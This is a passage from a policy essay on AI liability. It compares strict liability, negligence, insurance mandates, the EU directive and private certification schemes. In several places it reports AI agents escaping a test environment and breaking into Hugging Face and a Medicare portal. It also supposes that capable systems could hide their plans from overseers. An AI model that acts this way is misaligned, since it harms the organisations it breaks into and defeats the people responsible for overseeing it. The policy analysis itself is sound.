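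These bills reverse the direction of some earlier proposals. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would have given developers immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, used their products. To qualify, PYMNTS explains, developers would have had to publish key information about a model's design. That exchange makes some sense for a medical tool, because a doctor who understands its limits can catch its mistakes, but it would not help if a system acted without the doctor's review.

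### Strict liability in the states

State legislatures could impose strict liability without waiting for Congress. The New York and Rhode Island bills that Weil worked on in 2025 would impose it for some wrongs that nobody intended, and would let victims sue the original developer. Weil separately proposes compulsory insurance.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that takes the risk of human extinction seriously, published a model strict liability bill for legislators to adapt. The institute compares frontier AI with blasting and handling toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when they can't get the evidence held by the developer, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses that can't test or repair the model.

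The argument about evidence is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on any view about extinction. Strict liability would spare victims from having to reconstruct years of decisions about training and testing. A contract between a developer and a business can't normally take away a third party's rights, but it can determine whether the developer or the business finally pays. A state that wanted developers to bear the cost would therefore also have to limit how much of it they could pass on.

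If Congress followed the March framework, it could prevent states from passing some of these laws. The New York and Rhode Island bills exclude deliberate misuse, so they would mostly avoid the framework's ban on liability for third parties' conduct. A developer could still argue that strict liability regulates AI development, which the framework would leave to the federal government. The administration would then be telling victims to rely on liability while preventing states from strengthening it.

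### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union has also chosen product liability, but it has rewritten the law to cover software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems supplied without hardware, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not negligent.

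The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use for professional purposes.

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies or governments. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not count by themselves. Families who blame a chatbot for a death could therefore sue, but Hugging Face or a government whose website an agent had broken into could not. Someone who lost a place in a fitness class would also have no claim.

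Victims still have to prove a defect, their harm and a causal link between the two, but the directive makes this easier than in most American cases. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer might argue that no known test would have revealed the danger.

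The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped victims, who could include companies, sue for negligence under national law, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by someone else's AI agent therefore still depends mainly on its own country's rules.

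The directive does not provide for punitive damages or require developers to carry insurance. The old European law let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products, at no less than €70 million. The new directive abolishes that option, but in practice a manufacturer still cannot pay more than it has. A manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or supplied it for use. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory before its release would therefore probably fall outside the directive, and its victims would have to prove negligence.

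## Libertarian and industry objections to strict liability

Free-market thinkers disagree about whether liability is an alternative to regulation or another form of it. Hanson and Sacks treat it as an alternative. So does the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, whose interview on the subject Sacks shared on X in September 2026. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who also wants developers to pay for the damage they cause, complained in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* that this camp presents a good case for liability as a case against regulation.

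Others see strict liability as regulation by lawsuit. They include Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The libertarian magazine Reason objects even to the AI LEAD Act, which makes developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. The headline of its *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) calls Hawley's plans a "new legal and regulatory regime".

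*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) makes the fullest case against governing AI through lawsuits. Ball argues that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. He also considers lawsuits wasteful, because only about half the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

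The complaint that juries would set amateur standards applies to negligence, because under strict liability a jury doesn't decide how carefully a developer should have acted. Weil argues on the Institute for Law & AI's blog that liability also leaves the choice of precautions to companies. But the punitive damages he proposes would require juries to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which is harder than judging a developer's care.

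### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that liability should depend on the harm, not the tool. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. If only the algorithm brings extra liability, employers will avoid it, even where it would be fairer than the supervisor and easier to test and correct. Lyons prefers Utah's law, which requires businesses to tell consumers when they use generative AI and does not allow the use of AI as a defence to a consumer protection claim.

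His targets are laws like Colorado's, which covers discrimination in hiring, lending and similar decisions. Strict liability for catastrophe, though, might not need a new rule. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), written after the Hugging Face breach, points out that American tort law already has a framework for ultrahazardous activities, an older name for abnormally dangerous ones. Porcaro thinks advanced AI belongs there because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Applying the doctrine to software would be new, and Calo doubts that courts will do it on their own.

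Lyons's principle can also support new law. A company loses the same data whether a person or an AI agent breaks in, but the federal hacking statute requires intent, so it may apply only to the person. Treating equal harms equally would mean changing the statute. Lyons accepts the point in general, writing that if AI exposes a gap in the law's protection, the fault is with the law.

### Punishing harmful use

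a16z would aim the law at people who use AI to do harm, and leave the development of models alone. The firm invests in AI start-ups and would gain if developers owed less. It replies that its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it would also lose if unsafe products turned the public against AI.

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from a16z, argues that rules on development are a poor substitute for rules on harm. To reduce fraud, it says, a government should prosecute fraudsters rather than make every toolmaker write an assessment of possible misuse. Under its proposal, courts would presume that the user is liable for what a model produces in response to a prompt. A victim could overcome this presumption if the responsibility clearly lay with the developer, for example because it had designed the product for wrongdoing. The guide also suggests capping damages, barring old claims,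 and making each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault.

That last rule can leave victims with very little. Suppose a fraudster uses an AI model to steal $10 million, and a court puts 90 per cent of the fault on him and 10 per cent on the developer. If he has spent the money, the victims recover only the developer's share, $1 million.

Ball, who shares much of a16z's distrust of regulation, gives a good reason to doubt that punishing users is enough. If agents could commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to investigate each one while the developer had little duty to prevent more. He thinks it is unjust to leave taxpayers with that whole burden.

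The presumption also fits AI agents badly. The man whose agent allegedly hacked a booking system had given it a prompt, so a court would start by blaming him for a crime he may never have imagined. In a foom there might be no customer prompt, in which case the presumption would not apply, but the cap on damages still would. If the law capped damages at $10 billion, halving the chance of disaster would save the hypothetical $100 billion firm only $50 million a year instead of $500 million, and the precaution would still cost $3 billion.

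### Suing the richest defendant

Lawyers tend to sue whoever can pay. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic and that a Chinese start-up sold mainly to Westerners. If a business deployed Manus and it hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target for an American lawsuit, however small its part in the injury.

Solowey made the economic version of this argument in a 2024 Regulatory Review article, *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*. He opposed a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when customers used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He argued that a stockbroker has a compliance department and knows what it is about to do, and that even an amateur investor can ask a lawyer about one planned trade more cheaply than a developer can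 guard against every possible violation by every user. Making the developer pay would put the cost on a party that can do little to prevent violations, and would often let the guilty party escape.

The usual answer is that damages can deter only a defendant with money. But making a developer pay does nothing to deter a penniless fraudster, so it helps only if the developer could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. Solowey is probably right that a developer couldn't have done so for a broker's misconduct. When an agent breaks out of a test environment, however, the developer has the money and also built the environment, so Solowey's own test would assign liability to the developer. Cowen's lion example and Trout's case for exclusive liability rest on the same principle.

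### Benefits that developers don't capture

A developer that pays for all the harm from its model but keeps only part of the benefit will be too cautious. Suppose releasing a model would produce $100 billion of benefits, including $10 billion for the developer, and $20 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $80 billion from the release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10 billion, so it would withhold the model. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing and would release it.

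In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, gives this as a main reason for preferring negligence to strict liability. Ball also expects AI companies to capture only a small fraction of the value they create.

The argument changes the conclusion of Weil's example, in which a developer expects to gain $50 billion by taking a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected loss is $80 billion, so the world should refuse the gamble if only the developer gains. But if the developer keeps a tenth of the benefits, the world's expected gain is $500 billion. On those figures the world should accept, unless it also counts the future generations that Weil left out of the calculation.

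However, exempting developers from liability is a clumsy way to correct for this. The relief equals the damages they would have paid, so the most dangerous product gets the most relief. If the model in the first example did $150 billion of expected harm instead of $20 billion, a careful developer would still release it under negligence, and society would lose $50 billion. A government could keep strict liability and pay developers directly for the benefits. With a $15 billion subsidy, the developer would release the model that does $20 billion of harm and hold back the one that does $150 billion. The government would have to estimate the benefits, but so would a court that weighed them when judging negligence.

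The objection also applies more to the decision to release a model than to the care a developer takes. The invented firm's $3 billion precaution is worth buying however much users benefit from the model, as long as it doesn't make the model less useful. But some precautions do make a model less useful. a16z warns that a developer trying to bring the risk of illegal output close to zero might refuse whole subjects or give only generic answers. Suppose a filter prevents $1 billion of harm a year but costs the developer $0.5 billion in sales and users another $4 billion in lost usefulness. A strictly liable developer would install the filter, even though society would lose $4.5 billion to prevent $1 billion of harm.

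### Start-ups and open models

Lyons and a16z warn that large companies can afford lawyers, audits and insurance, but start-ups can't. In a16z's phrase, the result would be a "liability cartel" of companies rich enough to survive the lawsuits.

A small company can do great harm but has less to lose than a large one. A start-up worth $50 million that caused a $10 billion accident would pay at most 0.5 per cent of the damage, and exempting start-ups would add to that advantage. Still, some costs don't shrink with the company. If an insurer had to spend $1 million inspecting a developer before selling it a policy, the inspection would cost 2 per cent of the start-up's value but 0.001 per cent of a $100 billion firm's. Compulsory insurance would therefore favour large companies even if every premium were fair, unless someone else paid for the inspections.

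Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, usually can't monitor how people use them or stop users from removing the safeguards. Ball argues that any liability system would in practice be strict for these models, because the developer could always have been more careful by keeping the model closed. If so, replacing strict liability with negligence would do little to help these developers.

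Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most capable open models probably outweighed the extra risk. If the law required developers to have insurance, an insurer that disagreed might refuse to cover an open model, and the developer would have to keep it closed. Anyone who values open models has reason to object to that. But if the insurer is right about the danger, compulsory insurance is meant to prevent the model's open release.

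### Paying twice for the same injury

In a February 2026 working paper, Geistfeld concludes that making businesses insure injuries that health insurance already covers could hurt the people strict liability is meant to protect.

In a hypothetical example, a customer has a 1 per cent chance each year of being injured by an AI product and left with $10,000 of medical bills, so her expected bills are $100 a year. Her health insurer adds 20 per cent for its running costs and charges her $120 a year for cover. She could never prove negligence, so the seller pays nothing.

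The law then makes the seller strictly liable. The seller takes more care, which lowers the buyer's chance of injury to 0.8 per cent and the cost of her health cover to $96. If half the money in the tort system goes to lawyers and administration, as Ball reports, the seller must spend $160 to deliver an average of $80 to her. It adds the $160 to the price, so she pays $256 in total. If she is injured, she can collect from both insurers, and the second payment is worth an average of $80 a year. Her net cost is therefore $176 a year, which is $56 more than before, even though the product is safer.

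The result is the same if the health insurer can claim its money back from the seller's insurer, because the buyer would pay less for health cover but lose the second payment. Strict liability would have to reduce injuries by about 45 per cent to leave her no worse off.

Geistfeld's argument allows for either result, depending on how much of the harm insurance covers. If each injury also caused pain that she would pay $30,000 to avoid, the fall in risk from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth another $60 a year to her, and strict liability would be slightly better for her.

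The legal scholar Kyle Logue draws nearly the opposite lesson from health insurance. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, he observes that health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so customers have no financial reason to avoid those products. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault. In the example, the $160 added to the price would give the customer a financial reason to choose a safer product.

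### Ball's private governance

Ball would let developers earn protection from some lawsuits by meeting a higher standard of care. His plan works as follows:

- A government commission licenses private bodies, which write safety and security standards.
- A developer may ask one of these bodies to certify it, and the body then audits it every year.
- Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort over harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
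- The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it for breaking the standards.
- If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection.

The last rule gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier, since one client's disaster could expose all the others to lawsuits. Ball calls the rule a blunt instrument. A commission might well hesitate to use it if one developer's failure would expose half the industry.

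He justifies the protection by comparing AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. If a fraudster calls someone, the victim can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world where humans have the minds of apes, until someone discovers a spring whose water gives people intelligence and starts to sell it. If the seller were liable for everything people then did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long.

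The comparison between AI developers and phone companies is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse and watch for suspicious requests. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards developers should provide. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers all had some protection from lawsuits, but accepts that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Ball proposes a similar exchange of regulation for legal protection, except that AI developers could decline the regulation.

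A critic in The Dispatch notes that a developer will opt in to Ball's certificates only if it still considers liability too risky after taking reasonable care. Stricter liability would therefore make the certificates more valuable.

The plan leaves a developer fully liable if its own model escapes and harms outsiders. Ball says few people would dispute that, so he is much closer to Hanson on foom than his criticism of tort law suggests. The plan would treat a terrorist who used a model to make a weapon as a customer misusing a product. With full protection, a certified developer would owe nothing for the attack unless it had been at least grossly negligent. Ball would accept a version that protects developers only when the damage is below a threshold, for example $500 million. That would preserve liability for the disasters that matter most here, but a neutral party would have to estimate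 the damage before a court could hear the case.

### Regulatory markets and their critics

Ball took much of his plan from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the latest version of their proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the government sets the goals, and private regulators compete to find the best ways to meet them. Companies must have a regulator, but they can choose one and switch between them. Ball's plan would let developers go without one, and his commission would have no broad power to make rules, so the private bodies would have far more say over the goals.

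A required result is easiest to enforce when someone can measure it. The 2023 version of *Regulatory Markets* gives the example of banking, where a government could set a minimum level of access to credit. But no one can measure how well a regulator is preventing extinction until it has failed. The government could count near misses instead, such as escapes from test environments, but private regulators would share the developers' interest in keeping the count low.

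Free-market advocates disagree about these plans. Stout (2026) argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that private verifiers would need government licences, access to companies' systems, and the power to demand information and suspend certificates, which he thinks would only reorganise state oversight around new intermediaries. He would rather control access to the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps by checking customers' identities as banks do, and spread defensive AI as widely as possible.

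Stout and Weil both fear that verifiers who depend on developers for their income will be lenient. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who would lose money if it misjudged electrical equipment. He adds that legal protection narrows a developer's incentives, because a liable company gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, while a protected one gains only from precautions that keep its certificate.

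Ball's side replies that insurers aren't ready. In a comment on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, someone who appears to be Ball writes that insurers need a great deal of data from deployed AI before they can model the risk. The commenter still expects the best system to eventually include some kind of price, "either insurance literally or insurance by another name". Fathom, which turned Ball's idea into model legislation, argues in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers can't price AI risk until the government sets clear liability standards. That may be true, but a shield against lawsuits would also prevent many of the claims insurers could use to estimate what the risk costs.

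Legislators have been more willing to accept verifiers than complete protection from liability. Weil reports that California's SB 813, which would have shielded companies from tort liability, failed this session. Connecticut passed a trial scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have required the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which is closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan than to Ball's.

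Ball announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on the future of AI policy. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he still welcomes the spread of independent verifiers and wants states to experiment. He has kept the right to publish his own views but now works for a company that his liability shield would protect. He also expects the most important decisions to concern models that laboratories use internally before any release, for which his 2025 plan left ordinary liability in place.

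### Liability for catastrophes and near misses alone

Several of these objections lose their force if strict liability covers only catastrophes and near misses. Existing law would still govern Lyons's example of job applicants and Solowey's example of stockbrokers. Geistfeld's problem would also be smaller, because health insurers could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and punitive damages paid to the treasury would not duplicate anyone's health insurance. Where the law let developers insure against such awards, they would still pass on some of the cost.

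How much the rule threatens start-ups depends on what counts as a near miss. Few small companies train frontier models, but Hanson's list would cover many products that small companies make, and a $40 million bill for an agent's $1,000 mistake would bankrupt most young companies. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the rule to frontier developers.

The two sides remain furthest apart on misuse. Suppose a terrorist removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it to start a pandemic. He is plainly guilty but can't pay. The developer could have prevented the attack only by keeping the model closed or training it without the dangerous knowledge, and either precaution might have been a large loss to honest users. a16z would presume that the terrorist alone was liable, which would give the developer no reason to consider either precaution. Strict liability would give it a reason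 but would not account for the loss to honest users. Under Ramakrishnan's negligence rule, a court would weigh the benefit of each precaution against that loss, if it could estimate both.

Ramakrishnan also objects that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models, which everyone else depends on them to do. This objection becomes stronger as penalties increase. He concludes that tort law alone is inadequate, and in some ways perverse, and that the country urgently needs regulation before harm occurs. a16z suggests a smaller remedy, which is to give developers legal protection for promptly reporting failures to a federal agency. If that protection covered only the report itself, victims could still sue over the accident but would have to prove what happened from other evidence.

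## How AI safety advocates have received liability proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned about foom for longer than almost anyone. He cautiously welcomed Hanson's plan, saying, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." Hanson added the remark to his post on Overcoming Bias.

The condition is important because a system that escaped in one country could kill people in all of them. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a foom this year, and the rule halves that chance wherever courts enforce it. If the rule covered eight of the ten, the total chance would fall from almost 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. If four of those eight then moved to countries without the rule, the total would rise to about 8 per cent.

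Weil accepts that some development might move abroad. A court could still order a foreign developer to pay for injuries in the court's own country, but the money would be hard to collect if the developer kept its assets elsewhere. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

### McCluskey's case for compulsory insurance

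Peter McCluskey, who also takes extinction seriously, at first thought foom liability amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI. He changed his mind after comparing it with a pause. He reasoned that politicians, officials or industry committees would have to decide what a pause covered, whereas a laboratory or insurer that expected to pay for accidents would have better reasons to study the danger. He also thought liability was less likely than a pause to protect established companies or become a culture war issue.

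McCluskey would make the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He didn't expect a company like DeepMind to train a system that it thought had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, so he saw little need for a financial penalty in that case. He worried more about an overconfident laboratory whose system had, in his view, a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction but, in its insurer's view, a 5 per cent chance of causing a minor war. If the war would use up a $100 billion policy, a fair premium would be $5 billion. The laboratory would have to pay that or make its system safer, even if neither it nor the insurer believed in the extinction risk.

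Assuming that countries had agreed on such a rule, he guessed at what would follow:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Insurers refuse cover, and the rule becomes a permanent ban | 5% |
| The rule delays the careful laboratories, but others get around it | 55% |
| The rule delays advanced AI by a year or two and encourages safety research | 10% |
| Only a handful of large companies can afford the insurance | 10% |
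| Companies carry on despite the cost | 20% |

A foom liability law would have to define which software might foom, and McCluskey expected clever start-ups to get around the definition, as Uber got around the rules for taxis. Most likely, safety researchers would gain perhaps one to five years, but more reckless developers might then build the first dangerous systems. He couldn't tell whether that would make anyone safer.

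McCluskey put the overall chance of an important safety benefit at 5 per cent, which he still considered well worth having. Like liability, a pause would require a definition of risky research, and people would look for ways around it. McCluskey gives a decent reason to prefer liability to a pause, but little reason to expect either to work.

### The exchange in Lawfare

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published on the legal website Lawfare in May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued for giving liability a smaller role. They wrote that if they had to choose between lawsuits and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. But they thought tort law could help fill the gap until the United States had meaningful regulation, and could support the regulator afterwards.

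They still expected a good deal from tort law. In one of their examples, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought existing negligence law might well make the company pay. Two years later, something close to this example happened when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They also thought an industry would find it harder to capture many separate courts than a single agency.

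Their doubts about liability were strongest for disasters. A company can't pay more than it has, and judges sometimes cap damages below that amount because such large liability seems unfair. Lawsuits can take years or even decades, and most settle before a judge can make new law. Van der Merwe and colleagues also describe a "winner's curse", in which the developers most eager to release their models are those that consider them safest, whether or not they are right.

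Weil replied in August. He agreed that existing tort law can't deter very large harms, but argued that punitive damages for near misses could. Legislatures could announce the new rules before anyone was hurt, so slow courts need not matter. Compulsory insurance would deal with overconfident developers by giving a more cautious insurer a say in the decision. But insurers can suffer from the winner's curse too. If a developer gets quotes from five insurers, the lowest may come from the one that most underestimates the danger.

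He also argued that even the best safety rules would add little, because a company that expected to pay for accidents would already take any precaution clearly worth its cost. That holds for companies that can pay, but a regulator who knew about the hypothetical firm's $3 billion precaution could require it, while Weil's proposal would achieve the same result only if near misses were frequent.

Weil's opponents cite the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act only as an example of a legislature changing liability law, but he thought they were recommending it as a model. His criticism of the Act as a model applies better to Trout, who does want to copy its cap on liability. A government can cap what a reactor's operator owes and rely on safety rules for the rest because engineers know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to do that for a very capable AI system, so Weil wants developers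 and their insurers to bear the whole risk of a catastrophe.

Both sides want legislation, and both would combine lawsuits with some regulation. Weil admits that his insurance requirement is partly regulation, because it would stop a developer from releasing a model it couldn't insure.

AI safety advocates disagree about what to do while nobody knows how to make AI safe. Weil argues that an agency can't order a precaution that nobody has invented, so the law should reward companies for finding one. The Institute for Law & AI adds that safety rules require agreement about the danger, and that politics tends to amplify disagreement. Van der Merwe and colleagues reply, in effect, that companies' own estimates of the danger are unreliable, so the law should require the important precautions that already exist. For catastrophes, requiring precautions seems safer, because compulsory tests would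 matter a great deal if liability failed and would be a modest expense if it worked.

An economic model by Chen et al. gives some support to each side. Making companies pay more than the actual losses from ordinary accidents can stop them from giving AI products too much autonomy, much as Hanson and Weil hope. But liability alone can't produce the ideal amount of research into reducing extreme risks, and regulations that limit those risks can do better.

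Ramakrishnan and Weil have continued the argument. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil claimed that negligence law can't hold a developer liable for deciding to build a dangerous system, as long as the developer then takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a judge in Britain's House of Lords who wrote in 1951 that if people couldn't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they shouldn't play there. In 2014 a Pennsylvania court similarly held that a company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

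Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Victims would get much of the benefit of strict liability without having to find an expert on the model's training. The developer could still avoid paying by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

He thinks this possibility is valuable when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of harm after the cautious release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it would choose the more profitable release. A negligence rule would give it a reason to choose the cautious release, which might spare it from liability.

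### Objections on the forums

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil reported that most objections came from people who doubted the danger of AI or the political chances of his plan, and few from people who accepted the danger but disliked the plan itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI discuss policy, made both kinds of argument and urged safety researchers not to rush into supporting strict liability.

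The post argued that strict liability is unfair because it makes developers pay however careful they were, when nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. It also argued that judges would reintroduce fault under another name, as American judges have in product liability cases by requiring victims to prove a defect. It rejected comparisons with dynamite and wild animals because those had already hurt people and everyone agreed they were dangerous. The post put strict liability's chance of success below 15 per cent. It argued instead for a rule that makes the developer prove it was careful, like one used in lawsuits against airlines.

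Two replies weaken the argument about fairness. One commenter pointed out that somebody must bear the loss, and it seems worse to leave it with bystanders than with the company. Another argued that proving negligence would cost too much when the harm was small or moderate, so without strict liability, developers would in practice not be liable in those cases. Requiring the developer to prove it had been careful would help, but victims would still have to pay lawyers and experts to answer the developer's evidence.

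The comparison with dynamite looks stronger now that AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, although there has not yet been a catastrophe. The political forecast is harder to judge. Congress has not adopted strict liability, but a member has drafted a bill that would impose it for harm done by agents.

John Wentworth, a LessWrong writer who worries about extinction, wanted even stricter liability. In *Principles for product liability with application to AI* (2023), he argued that some users will always misuse a product, so the law should usually make the manufacturer pay, giving it a reason to design its products with misuse in mind. He denied that this would amount to a ban, because a railway whose sparks burn a farmer's crops can pay for them and keep running if the trains are worth more than the crops.

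Readers tested the idea on the attacks of 11 September 2001. If Boeing had been liable for the misuse of its aircraft, the damage in New York alone would have cost it about $35 billion by one estimate. Another reader thought a bill of about that size was comparable to Boeing's market value at the time. Wentworth replied that aircraft obviously produce far more value than that, and that manufacturers would raise prices and buy insurance to cover the risk. That may work for aircraft, but it depends on insurers being willing to cover the worst case.

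Wentworth rejected punitive damages because a company that must pay far more than the harm it causes may stop doing something worthwhile. A reader replied that Hanson wants punitive damages because nobody can collect after a foom. Wentworth had allowed one possible exception, for common injuries that few victims sue over. Extinction isn't common, but its victims could never sue, so the same reasoning should apply. That reasoning supports Weil's award better than Hanson's, since Weil tries to match the expected loss, while Hanson lets legislators choose a multiplier that could be far too high or too low.

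Another commenter saw no libertarian solution to extinction and wanted a worldwide regulator set up quickly, backed by the American military if necessary. Wentworth agreed that liability would fall far short of the ideal incentive against extinction, but he still thought it would make companies look for safety problems before a release and delay the release if they found one.

### Races that liability doesn't slow

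Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's carelessness can spread because its competitors feel they have to keep up. Weil gives an example in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and begin to catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. A court might make OpenAI pay, but it couldn't plausibly hold Meta liable for starting the chain of events.

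Weil, the lawyer who did most to put liability at the centre of AI policy, did not think it would be enough to stop a race. In 2024 he suggested that governments might need to regulate open models directly, and that antitrust exemptions might help companies slow down together. Sacks rejected the same kind of exemption in September 2026, when he told the companies to rely on liability.

A race is especially hard to stop if the winner takes almost everything. Suppose the hypothetical firm could rush its next model and raise its chance of winning a $2 trillion market from 10 to 15 per cent, a gain worth $100 billion to the firm. Rushing would also raise the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 to 3 per cent, which adds $20 billion of expected harm. The firm would expect to pay only $2 billion of that, because it has only $100 billion to lose.

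The firm would rush even if it could pay for the whole disaster, because a $20 billion liability is still much less than a $100 billion prize. Most of the prize would come from its competitors, so society might gain little from the rush while bearing all the extra danger. Damages would have to reach five times the harm to stop the firm. The usual economic argument for liability leaves this problem out because it assumes that a firm's profits roughly reflect what it adds to society.

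A firm that expects to lose everything is no easier to deter. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for and is awaiting judgment. Suppose the invented firm expects to owe $150 billion. Its only hope might be to rush out a model with a one-in-five chance of earning $100 billion. If the model succeeds, the firm survives with $50 billion. If it fails or causes a second disaster, the shareholders are no worse off, because they would have lost everything anyway.

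The heavy awards that Hanson and Weil want for near misses could put more firms in this position. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law might help a little, because a jury could turn against a developer that behaved recklessly before its trial.

Governments are even harder to influence through liability. Many can't be sued without their consent, and Weil notes that officials respond more to politics than to damages. He accepts that liability would have little effect on a country's leading laboratories if the government took them over, although most regulation would also be less effective.

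### Catastrophes without warning

Weil's near-miss damages also fail if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. A reader of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* on LessWrong worried that lawsuits might deter only "small" incidents. The discussion also covered a laboratory accident that kills tens of millions of people, which would be far too large for tort law. One contributor thought the threat of bankruptcy would be enough, at least to prevent a second such accident. But the invented firm would rather risk bankruptcy than pay for the precaution, and deterring a second accident does not help if the first causes extinction.

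People outside the safety movement often find a sudden AI catastrophe implausible. In *Natural pacing through human accountability*, Biilmann (2026) writes that a jump from "all is good" to extermination, with no major accident in between, seems the least likely part of the story. Biilmann, whose company Netlify hosts websites, wants the law to treat an attack by a company's AI agents much like an attack by its employees.

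The breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal support him, since they gave people a warning while the harm was still limited. But people eventually caught the systems involved. A more capable system might hide its plans until it no longer needed to, so a long period without accidents could mean either that developers had become safer or that their systems had become better at hiding. Anyone who thinks the second explanation is likely has good reason to want inspections inside the laboratories as well as lawsuits.

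### After the administration embraced liability

When Sacks and other allies of the administration began promoting liability in September 2026, Marcus accused them of using it as an excuse to avoid new regulation. He also hinted that investors like Sacks might be thinking of their investments.

Marcus had made a similar argument to the Senate in May 2023. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits would make many lawyers rich but could take a decade. Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought that was slower than Congress. Hawley had a point, since Congress still hadn't passed a law to regulate frontier AI more than three years later. By then, according to Marcus, he had come to support both liability and regulation.

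Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, also wanted both. She pointed out that cars, aircraft, drugs and financial services have government standards, checks, incident investigations and liability. These policies support one another. In aviation, for example, investigators find out why an aeroplane crashed, regulators can require a repair, and victims can use the evidence in court. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban asked who would write new laws for AI, or work out how existing ones applied.

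Sacks was less opposed to regulation than Marcus's criticism suggests. He told CBS News that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). But he told Bloomberg that the country should have some transparency and audit standards, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies (relayed by the Chinese site ifeng in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026). Ramakrishnan also wants independent outsiders to check developers' work. A law along those lines would give victims better evidence, though it wouldn't require developers to take any particular precaution.

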